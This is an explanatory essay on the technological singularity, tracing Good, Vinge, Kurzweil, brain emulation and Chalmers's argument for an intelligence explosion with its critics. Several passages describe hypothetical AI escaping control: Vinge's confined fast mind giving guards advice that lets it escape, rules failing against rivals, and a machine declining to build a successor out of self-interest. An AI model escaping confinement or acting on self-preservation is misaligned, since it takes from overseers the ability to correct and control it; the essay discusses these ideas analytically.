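# The technological singularity: intelligence explosion and mind uploading

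## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "mind uploading" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, that would be too fast or too strange to predict with earlier models of the world. In most versions of the idea, machines design better machines. In some, people also take part through whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as the brain would. Mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have used the word "singularity" to mean different things.

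The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created game theory and worked on early computers. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines. He gave no date for the conversation and used no quotation marks, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word, although later writers usually credit von Neumann.

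In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having an ordinary value, often because it becomes infinite. Take 1/(10 − t), with t in years. The value is 0.1 at the start, 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years. At year ten there is no value at all, because the formula divides by zero. Exponential growth never does this. Something that doubles every year becomes enormous, but on any date you care to name it is still a finite number. The difference lies in the doubling time: 1/(10 − t) doubles in half of whatever time remains, then in half of what remains after that, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year ten. (Mathematicians also have a narrower meaning for "essential singularity": a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, and so settles on none. Ulam didn't explain whether he had that in mind.)

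Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, compared the future to a black hole in a January 1983 magazine column, which the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry reproduces. He wrote that once people create minds greater than their own, history reaches a turning point that is as hard to see past as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. According to general relativity, matter at the center of a black hole reaches infinite density, and no light or signal can escape from inside the surrounding boundary, called the event horizon.

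The formula suggests growth without limit, while the black hole suggests a future that nobody can see into, and either could be true without the other. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that the known laws of physics rule out infinite speed or intelligence. He uses "singularity" to mean a runaway increase in intelligence that may well stop at a physical limit.

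### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who did much to spread these ideas, grew annoyed at seeing them mixed together. His *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) separates accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict.

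The best-known advocate of accelerating change is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress speeds up exponentially because people use the methods from one stage to create the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. In his account, when a method can't be improved much further, a new one replaces it and the growth continues. Kurzweil applies the same law to biological evolution and treats technology as its continuation.

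The evidence is best for computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. The trend continued from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which suggests that it was not peculiar to the silicon chip.

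Progress in general is much harder to plot, since it has no agreed unit. Kurzweil nonetheless holds that its overall rate doubles about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), translates this into growth of 7% a year and concludes that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong. If the rate had always doubled every ten years, half of all the progress in human history up to 2001 would have happened after 1991, which might be true of computing power but is hard to believe of medicine or farming.

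Kurzweil's singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of this curve. Growth there stays finite and continuous, though it would look like a rupture to people with today's minds. Kurzweil also thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and he makes many claims about it himself.

Vinge advocates the event horizon view and doubts that anyone can predict what happens after the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded" because superhuman minds have arrived. In Vinge's reading, von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, which without such minds would lead only to a glut of technical riches. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The argument is that you would have to play chess as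 well as Deep Blue to know where it would move, so a future controlled by smarter minds is absolutely unpredictable. I think the example proves less than that, because even a mediocre player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can confidently predict that it will win.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one. Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the best humans in nearly every field; Chalmers suggests a gap as wide as the one between the smartest human and a mouse. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

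Yudkowsky compares the strong form of the claim to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process runs away if ten improvements lead to eleven more and those to twelve, but fizzles out if ten lead to nine and those to eight. A runaway process does not have to be fast. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* page describes a loop that continues until it reaches some limit, and distinguishes a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff" only by how quickly it gets there. More recent writers also distinguish explosions by what the AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and better chip production.

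Someone can hold any one of these views and reject the other two. An engineer might expect computing to keep getting cheaper until 2099, along a curve smooth enough to plan by, but think that machines will never take over their own design. This engineer believes in accelerating change, but not in the horizon or the explosion. A novelist might think technology is slowing down, but expect biologists to one day produce a single person far cleverer than anyone before, whose actions nobody can foresee and who cannot make anybody cleverer still. The novelist believes only in the horizon. An AI researcher might see invention getting harder in most fields, yet expect one sufficiently good AI to set off an intelligence explosion whose outcome is predictable in outline, because physics limits how far it can go.

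So evidence for one claim can have no bearing on the others. A chart of computer prices does not show that a machine can improve itself. If machines started improving themselves, the chart would probably stop being a good guide, because it records the pace of human engineers.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which each generation thinks faster than the last but not necessarily better. The argument for a speed explosion begins with human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can. Suppose such AIs design computer chips and need two years, as they experience time, to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three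 months. The total approaches four years but never exceeds it. This is the same pattern as 1/(10 − t), with every doubling using up half of the remaining time, and here too physical limits would stop the process before the speed became infinite.

Nothing in that story makes the AIs any wiser. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and he does not regard it as trivial. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have some 2,700 years to plan an escape for each day that passed outside. But running a mind faster does not give it new abilities. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run through at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Similarly, moving a copied brain to a faster computer would give it more time to think but would not change its talents.

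### Emulating a brain and uploading a person

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is the map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. A working model of a brain needs both this map and rules for how each part responds to the signals it receives.

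In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic plan as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. They borrow the term "emulation" from computer science, and distinguish it from simulation, which mimics outward results but not necessarily the internal causes that produce them. For example, a program that emulates a mechanical clock works out how each gear pushes the next, whereas a simulation need only display the right time.

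An emulation can leave out some physical detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but usually ignores the electrical currents inside the chips. Proponents of brain emulation hope that some level of detail well above individual atoms will likewise be enough. The copy also doesn't have to think the same next thought as the original. Brains are noisy, and small differences can grow, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behavior expected from the original under the same noise. People also use "emulation" for a single running copy, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em".

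Sandberg and Bostrom set out levels of success for brain emulation, and they place emulating a generic human brain and copying a particular person's brain at different levels. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behavior and can learn as people learn. It might learn French or chemistry, but it need not remember anyone's childhood. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. If the brain is an animal's, someone who knew the animal well should be able to recognize it in the emulation.

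Sandberg and Bostrom list further criteria that behavior alone may not settle. These include whether the emulation has the same kind of conscious experiences as the original, and whether it continues the original person's life, so that someone about to be scanned would have reason to care about its future as their own. People often call any brain emulation "uploading". In the stricter sense, mind uploading is the transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer, usually by emulating that person's brain. The question of whether the person survives therefore matters more for mind uploading than for a generic emulation, which could do useful research without continuing anyone's life.

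Brain emulation could cause an intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to critics, that copying a brain by brute force could produce human-level AI even if researchers had little theoretical understanding of how brains produce intelligence. They could then experiment on the copy to work out the theory. If many copies ran at high speed, they might do much of that research themselves, including designing their successors.

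An intelligence explosion could also lead to brain emulation. AI built on different principles might reach superintelligence first, then solve the scanning and modeling problems that human neuroscientists could not. People might then upload themselves, as Chalmers suggests, to keep a significant place among minds far more capable than their own.

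## What did Good and Vinge argue?

I. J. Good spoke of an "explosion" in December 1958, more than six years before the paper that made the idea famous. He was lecturing at an IBM laboratory on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form concepts such as "square" and "circle" without anyone programming them in. Most of the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), concerns nerve cells and how closely a designer should copy them. Good waits until the last page of text to ask what would happen if somebody succeeded.

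Good argued that once a machine was capable enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an explosion would then occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

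Good thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it neared some critical size, so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore valued work on programs that imitated intelligence on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Such a threshold could make the change sudden even if no machine ever improved another.

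Good remarked in passing that it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Brute-force brain emulation depends on the same hope, though Good was thinking about how nerve cells connect in general and had no plan to scan anyone's brain. He thought the odds were better than even that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a hundred years. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

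### From a definition to an explosion

Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine would also outdo people at designing machines, so it could produce successors superior to itself. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would be far less intelligent than the machines. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make.

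Good concluded more than his definition supports. The machine he defined can design far better than any human engineer, but it may not be able to design something better than itself. Even if it can, the next improvement could be large or tiny. Chalmers later rebuilt the argument and stated assumptions of this kind explicitly.

Good's argument also starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than we are. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because people already had an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no grounds for that figure, and if the last step cost a thousand times as much, machines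 might stay near the human level for a long while.

Good addressed one objection from science fiction, a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

Good's "last invention" claim held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because people would have to rely on the machine's advice before they knew how to control it. In 1959 Good had at least made the designers responsible for giving the machines the right aim, but he did not explain how they could do so. Vinge later credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any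 more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

Good recognized the danger. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, so Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant. He also wondered whether it could feel pain, and whether people ought to dismantle it once it became obsolete.

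Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million on the machine before it existed, so it would have to be cheaper than a neuron-by-neuron model. He thought the brain's own way of saving effort showed how this could be done.

### Why Good wrote about meaning

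The intelligence explosion takes up a few paragraphs of a paper nearly sixty pages long. Much of the rest is a theory of how brains store and recall meaning. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that have come to fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that can belong to many assemblies and that stay active for some seconds after a whole assembly stops firing. In this theory, you are conscious only of the currently active assembly. The subassemblies that remain active from earlier assemblies push related assemblies toward firing, and one of those becomes your next thought.

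The meaning of a statement, for a particular listener, lies in the subassemblies it leaves behind. Good proposed a way to measure it. Take any assembly A that might fire next, and compare how probable it is after the listener hears statement S with how probable it is after the listener hears that S is false:

log [ P(A | told S) / P(A | told not-S) ]

Together, these values for every possible combination of next thought, preceding train of thought and frame of mind represent what S means to that listener. If you are eight times as likely to think of an umbrella on hearing "it is raining" as on hearing that it is not, then, with logarithms to base 2, the value for that thought is 3 for the statement and −3 for its denial. Good compared S with its denial rather than silence because someone who already believed S would hardly react to hearing it again, and belief shouldn't change what a sentence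 means.

Good thought brains store meanings because this takes fewer links than storing wordings. If every idea can be put in a hundred different wordings and a brain links N pairs of ideas, storing wordings would take 100 × 100 links for each pair, or 10,000N in all, while storing meanings would take only N. An expensive machine would need to save links in the same way. It would also need to be good at language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

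Good expected a large neural network with the right settings to learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so he did not think designers had to solve the problem of meaning first. He believed this could work because of the theory of subassemblies. He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters tuned to one another.

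Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built "within the twentieth century". He finished the text in May 1964, which left about 36 years. No machine met his definition by the end of the century, and none does in late 2026. One missed forecast at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence of poor judgment, but his more definite 1959 guess was also wrong. He was far more accurate about what the machine would be like. He described a huge neural network that runs in parallel, learns partly by reinforcement and handles language with ease. Apart from the radio links he suggested between its parts, that fairly describes today's leading AI systems.

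### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, who came to the subject as a novelist, first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview quoted by the SF Dictionary, he recalled realizing there that if people ever created a human-equivalent intelligence, they would soon no longer supply the creative drive, and the results would be in some sense unknowable. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 *Omni* column, with its image of the black hole, his "first in-print fling" at the idea. In the column he complained that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

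Ten years later he turned the complaint into an argument, in a paper for a NASA symposium held in March 1993. Vinge named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
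- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident that one would work. But the first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge added in a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly. The four routes are therefore not independent, because a stall in hardware would set them all back.

Vinge relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec for the hardware trend. Moravec had charted the growth of computing power in a 1988 book. In August 1992, most participants at a workshop on building a thinking machine accepted his estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, which would put parity between 2002 and 2032. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is nearly the same range.

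The workshop had two dissenting minorities. One held that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. The other suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every year, the first gap would close in about 10 years and the second in about 33. If it doubled every two years, they would take about 20 and 66 years.

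Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The hardware trend is therefore a decent reason to expect no thinking machines before 2005, but a much weaker reason to expect them by 2030, because the number of false starts can't be predicted from computer speeds.

No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, and Vinge's range has four years left. He also wrote in the paper's abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. That version is hard to check because nobody can tell whether the means exist until someone uses them. The range has held up well for a forecast made in 1993, and given recent progress in AI, a date in its final years no longer seems far-fetched. If a superhuman machine appeared in 2029, the other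 half of his prediction, that the human era would end shortly afterwards, would still be open.

### If no singularity comes

Vinge's 1993 paper also describes what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become aware. The period would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

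In 1998 Vinge suggested that software might be the obstacle instead. He imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never been possible. He had the essayist cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum capability of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Increasing computing power from one unit to a thousand would then bring the same gain as increasing it from a thousand to a million. Large systems would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure how effective software is.

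Vinge named signs to watch for. If programmers went on engineering every step of their systems, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If unpredictable, biological-looking methods began to produce the most powerful systems, and people were describing those systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years, the singularity was probably on its way. Neural networks, which learn from data and work in ways their makers struggle to explain, came to dominate AI research in the early 2010s. This was the result Vinge hoped for, on roughly his schedule, but it shows only that one obstacle was smaller than he feared.

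### Amplifying people

Most discussion of superhuman minds was about AI, but Vinge thought "intelligence amplification" was probably much easier than AI. This term covers two of his four routes, networks and human-computer links. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, so building outward from a human mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building all of it into a machine. He judged that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

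Some of Vinge's proposals were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Others involved linking computers directly to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be harder still, and might work only if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, so Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos.

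Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would offer a safer path to the singularity, but he reported that he had not found one. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, and an amplified human would keep that trait. A mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". Vinge claimed only that amplification might give people more options.

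### Fast minds and strange minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He drew the distinction while arguing about whether superhuman machines could be controlled. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines or building rules into them, and examining their results before using them. Vinge thought confinement would fail even against a mind that was only fast, because a prisoner with thousands of years to think would eventually give its guards helpful advice that also let it escape. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favor the rival. He expected the same competition to defeat any attempt to ban such machines.

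Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. If it ran at a million times human speed, it would experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on minds of this sort, but that strongly superhuman minds, though harder to describe, were a better guide to the future.

Vinge's most definite claim about strong superhumanity was that such minds could communicate at varying speeds, including speeds far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Vinge thought that ideas of good and evil built around separate, unchanging people would not fit such a world.

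Uploading is not one of Vinge's four routes, although copying and merging sound like it. In 1998 he explained that he had not ruled it out. Uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible, but its simplest form yields only weak superhumanity.

### Is the future really unknowable?

Vinge used to describe the singularity as a point beyond which "things are completely unknowable", in a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly quoted in an Elon University profile. The philosopher Max More recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge liked to say you could explain the modern world to Mark Twain but never to a goldfish, and that after the singularity we would be in the goldfish's position.

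In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set out to test Vinge's idea of the singularity. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The most frequent criticism was of Vinge's claim that we cannot know what would follow the singularity.

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison. A goldfish fails to understand people, he argued, because it cannot grasp anything abstract. Humans can, and they have general languages and several sciences of mind to help them. A creature with that ability should be able to understand a cleverer one in outline, if slowly, so Hanson thought the future was only as uncertain as usual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it, barring a serious mistake, and that those values would help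 predict what it did. He also pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because no one could tell which actions would help.

Vinge conceded much to Hanson. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against him, only an intuition. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he insisted that nothing in his singularity becomes infinite. He had even come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a human's but draws on extraordinarily good intuition, as people draw on mental processes they are not aware of. He also agreed that people should keep speculating, and wrote that this would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly.

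The milder claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't support the black-hole image, because something "less understandable" can still be partly understood, while an event horizon lets nothing out. Bostrom's last point seems the most damaging to the strong version. Vinge himself had written in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions, but this freedom is useless to anyone who can't foresee any of the results.

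Hanson was largely satisfied and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce superhuman minds and a world that is hard to imagine. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Vinge argued for such speed mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would bring a similar jump.

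Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, and offered two facts against it. Progress sped up enormously between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, though human neurons ran no faster. Over the last century, computers became vastly faster, but progress hardly sped up, at least as economists measure it. Neither fact rules out a jump once machines do the research themselves, because people were still setting the pace in both periods. But they mean that faster processors alone are a poor reason to expect a billion years' worth of change in a few years.

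## Is the argument for an intelligence explosion sound?

Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably" from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. In 2010 Chalmers set out what else has to be true. In outline, his argument runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI above the human level.
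3. If there is AI above the human level, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers argues from three premises, which he calls equivalence, extension and amplification, that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. In this argument, an AI reaches the human level when it matches an average person but exceeds that level only when it surpasses the most intelligent person. The extension premise therefore covers the whole distance from average intelligence to slightly above the human maximum.

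### What the qualifications do

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

The deadlines still rule out some slow routes to superintelligence. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would bring superintelligence eventually anyway. Chalmers replied in 2012 that three IQ points a decade add up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. But if the last two steps can take decades each, superintelligence could also arrive over sixty or eighty years, which most people would not call an explosion.

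A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a ban, that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. Chalmers avoided defining it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would reduce the argument to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If nobody is able to build a mind cleverer than a human one, the extension premise is false, but that inability is not a defeater.

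### Emulation as proof of possibility

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is based on brain emulation. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions follow laws, as those of every other organ seem to. People will be able to emulate this machine, since they can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as they like. An emulation would behave roughly as the brain does, which is all Chalmers requires of human-level AI. He deliberately measures intelligence by behavior, because a machine with superintelligent output would change the world even if the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block are right that an emulation might lack a mind.

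The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, and that it would count as AI because the argument doesn't require AI to be a computer program. This reply saves the premise, but the device would be an artificial brain, and if Penrose is right, software still couldn't emulate a brain. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that something like a nonphysical mind steers the brain and that nobody can copy or create it. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind but doesn't treat the question as closed.

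Twenty-six commentaries on the paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to the first batch, notes that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen both resist the emulation argument. Greenfield thinks the brain does not work by computation, and Heylighen thinks it cannot be separated from its surroundings. Chalmers answers Heylighen that the body and surroundings could be simulated too, which would take more computing power but change nothing in principle. He guessed that neuroscientists would simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed another century for any remaining structure and one more for the body and environment. The argument therefore gives good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but hardly any reason to expect it soon.

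Chalmers also argued from evolution. Variation and selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman objected that only creatures that did evolve intelligence can ask how hard it was, so people would find that it had evolved on their planet even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. Octopuses are some evidence that it wasn't that hard, because they evolved to be fairly clever on a separate branch. Chalmers took the objection seriously enough to give evolution a secondary role and rest the premise mainly on emulation.

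### Getting past the human level

Chalmers supports the extension premise by appealing to an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

Emulation has the same weakness, because once a copy is faithful enough to behave like the original, making it more faithful doesn't make it smarter. Even a perfect emulation of the most intelligent person alive would only equal that person, while the premise requires something more intelligent. Chalmers accepts this and says that another path would have to supplement emulation.

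Chalmers suggests several ways to get from brain emulation to greater intelligence. Scientists could study the copies, set many fast ones to work on AI research, or alter an emulated brain to make it more intelligent. Only the last option extends emulation itself. It requires knowing which alterations help, which scientists would not learn just by copying a brain by brute force. Running the emulation faster would not be enough, because Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent.

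Emulation isn't an extendible method, but the premise still holds if emulation soon leads to one. Chalmers thinks machine learning and artificial evolution are better candidates, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run the process for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. He is probably right, but this stage of the argument requires only a small extension.

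### The proportionality thesis

The step to superintelligence is much longer. Suppose people build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the new AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

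Now suppose that each gain is half the one before, so that the first AI is 10% better than its makers, the next 5% better than that, and the next 2.5%. Each machine is still better than the one that built it, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first AI's makers. Good had argued only that a very intelligent machine could design a better one, which is true in both series, but only the first series leads to superintelligence.

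The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. However, there is no agreed scale on which one AI could be 10% more intelligent than another. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this objection, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes. Chalmers also admits that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts it to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of what counts as a big difference.

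Chalmers's other answer is to drop intelligence from the argument. The argument then needs some ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming AI, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If better programmers write AI that programs better still, programming skill explodes. Scientific reasoning explodes too, provided large enough gains in programming eventually bring gains in science. This version is easier to test, because people can measure programming skill. But the link might be missing. A machine could become superb at writing AI and stay mediocre at making peace between countries. Chalmers expects it could at least build another machine that was good at peacemaking, though he regards the strength of such links as an open question.

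His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Turing's achievements are also a reason to doubt that his advantage in design ability was small. These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis without support, though they do not show that it is false.

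A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody, in which a "superteacher" is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because a pupil's brain can absorb only so much. The comparison is not exact, because an AI designer can change the learner as well as the teaching. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, and it fails at the step where Good's argument needs proportionality.

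In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that the whole argument might depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Awret's summary suggests that one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did doubt it, because greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. McDermott came close to the same objection when he pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every step to be at least as large as the first. That answer is logically correct, but it doesn't show that steps that large are achievable.

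### What could stop the process

There might be limits to what anyone can build. Human beings could already be near the maximum possible intelligence, although it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had recently reached it. Or higher intelligence might be possible but beyond what humans can build. Walsh thinks it is self-centered to treat the human level as the critical threshold for self-improvement. But the threshold could also be lower, and Chalmers notes that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that machines belong to a class of computing systems that cannot create anything in a higher class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for improvement within it.

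Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious of the ways in which a premise could be false. But he argued that even a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a huge gain in speed and numbers, might have much the same effect as an intelligence explosion. He gave the example of a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years to build the first atomic bomb. Such a being would be far beyond us, he argued, even if none of its individual ideas was better than a good physicist's.

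The argument's wording excludes the true defeaters, which are lack of motive and outside events. Chalmers thought lack of motive was the most likely to matter. People may decide not to build such machines or may forbid it, and an AI may see that a more capable successor is not in its own interest. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to stop the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build the machines first. A single AI that strongly wanted to build better AI could be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance if it came first, but existing AIs might be able to block it if it came later.

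Outside events such as wars, accidents and shortages could stop an intelligence explosion. Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or some other resource, but Chalmers expected the energy supply to last for many generations of machines and the machines to find more.

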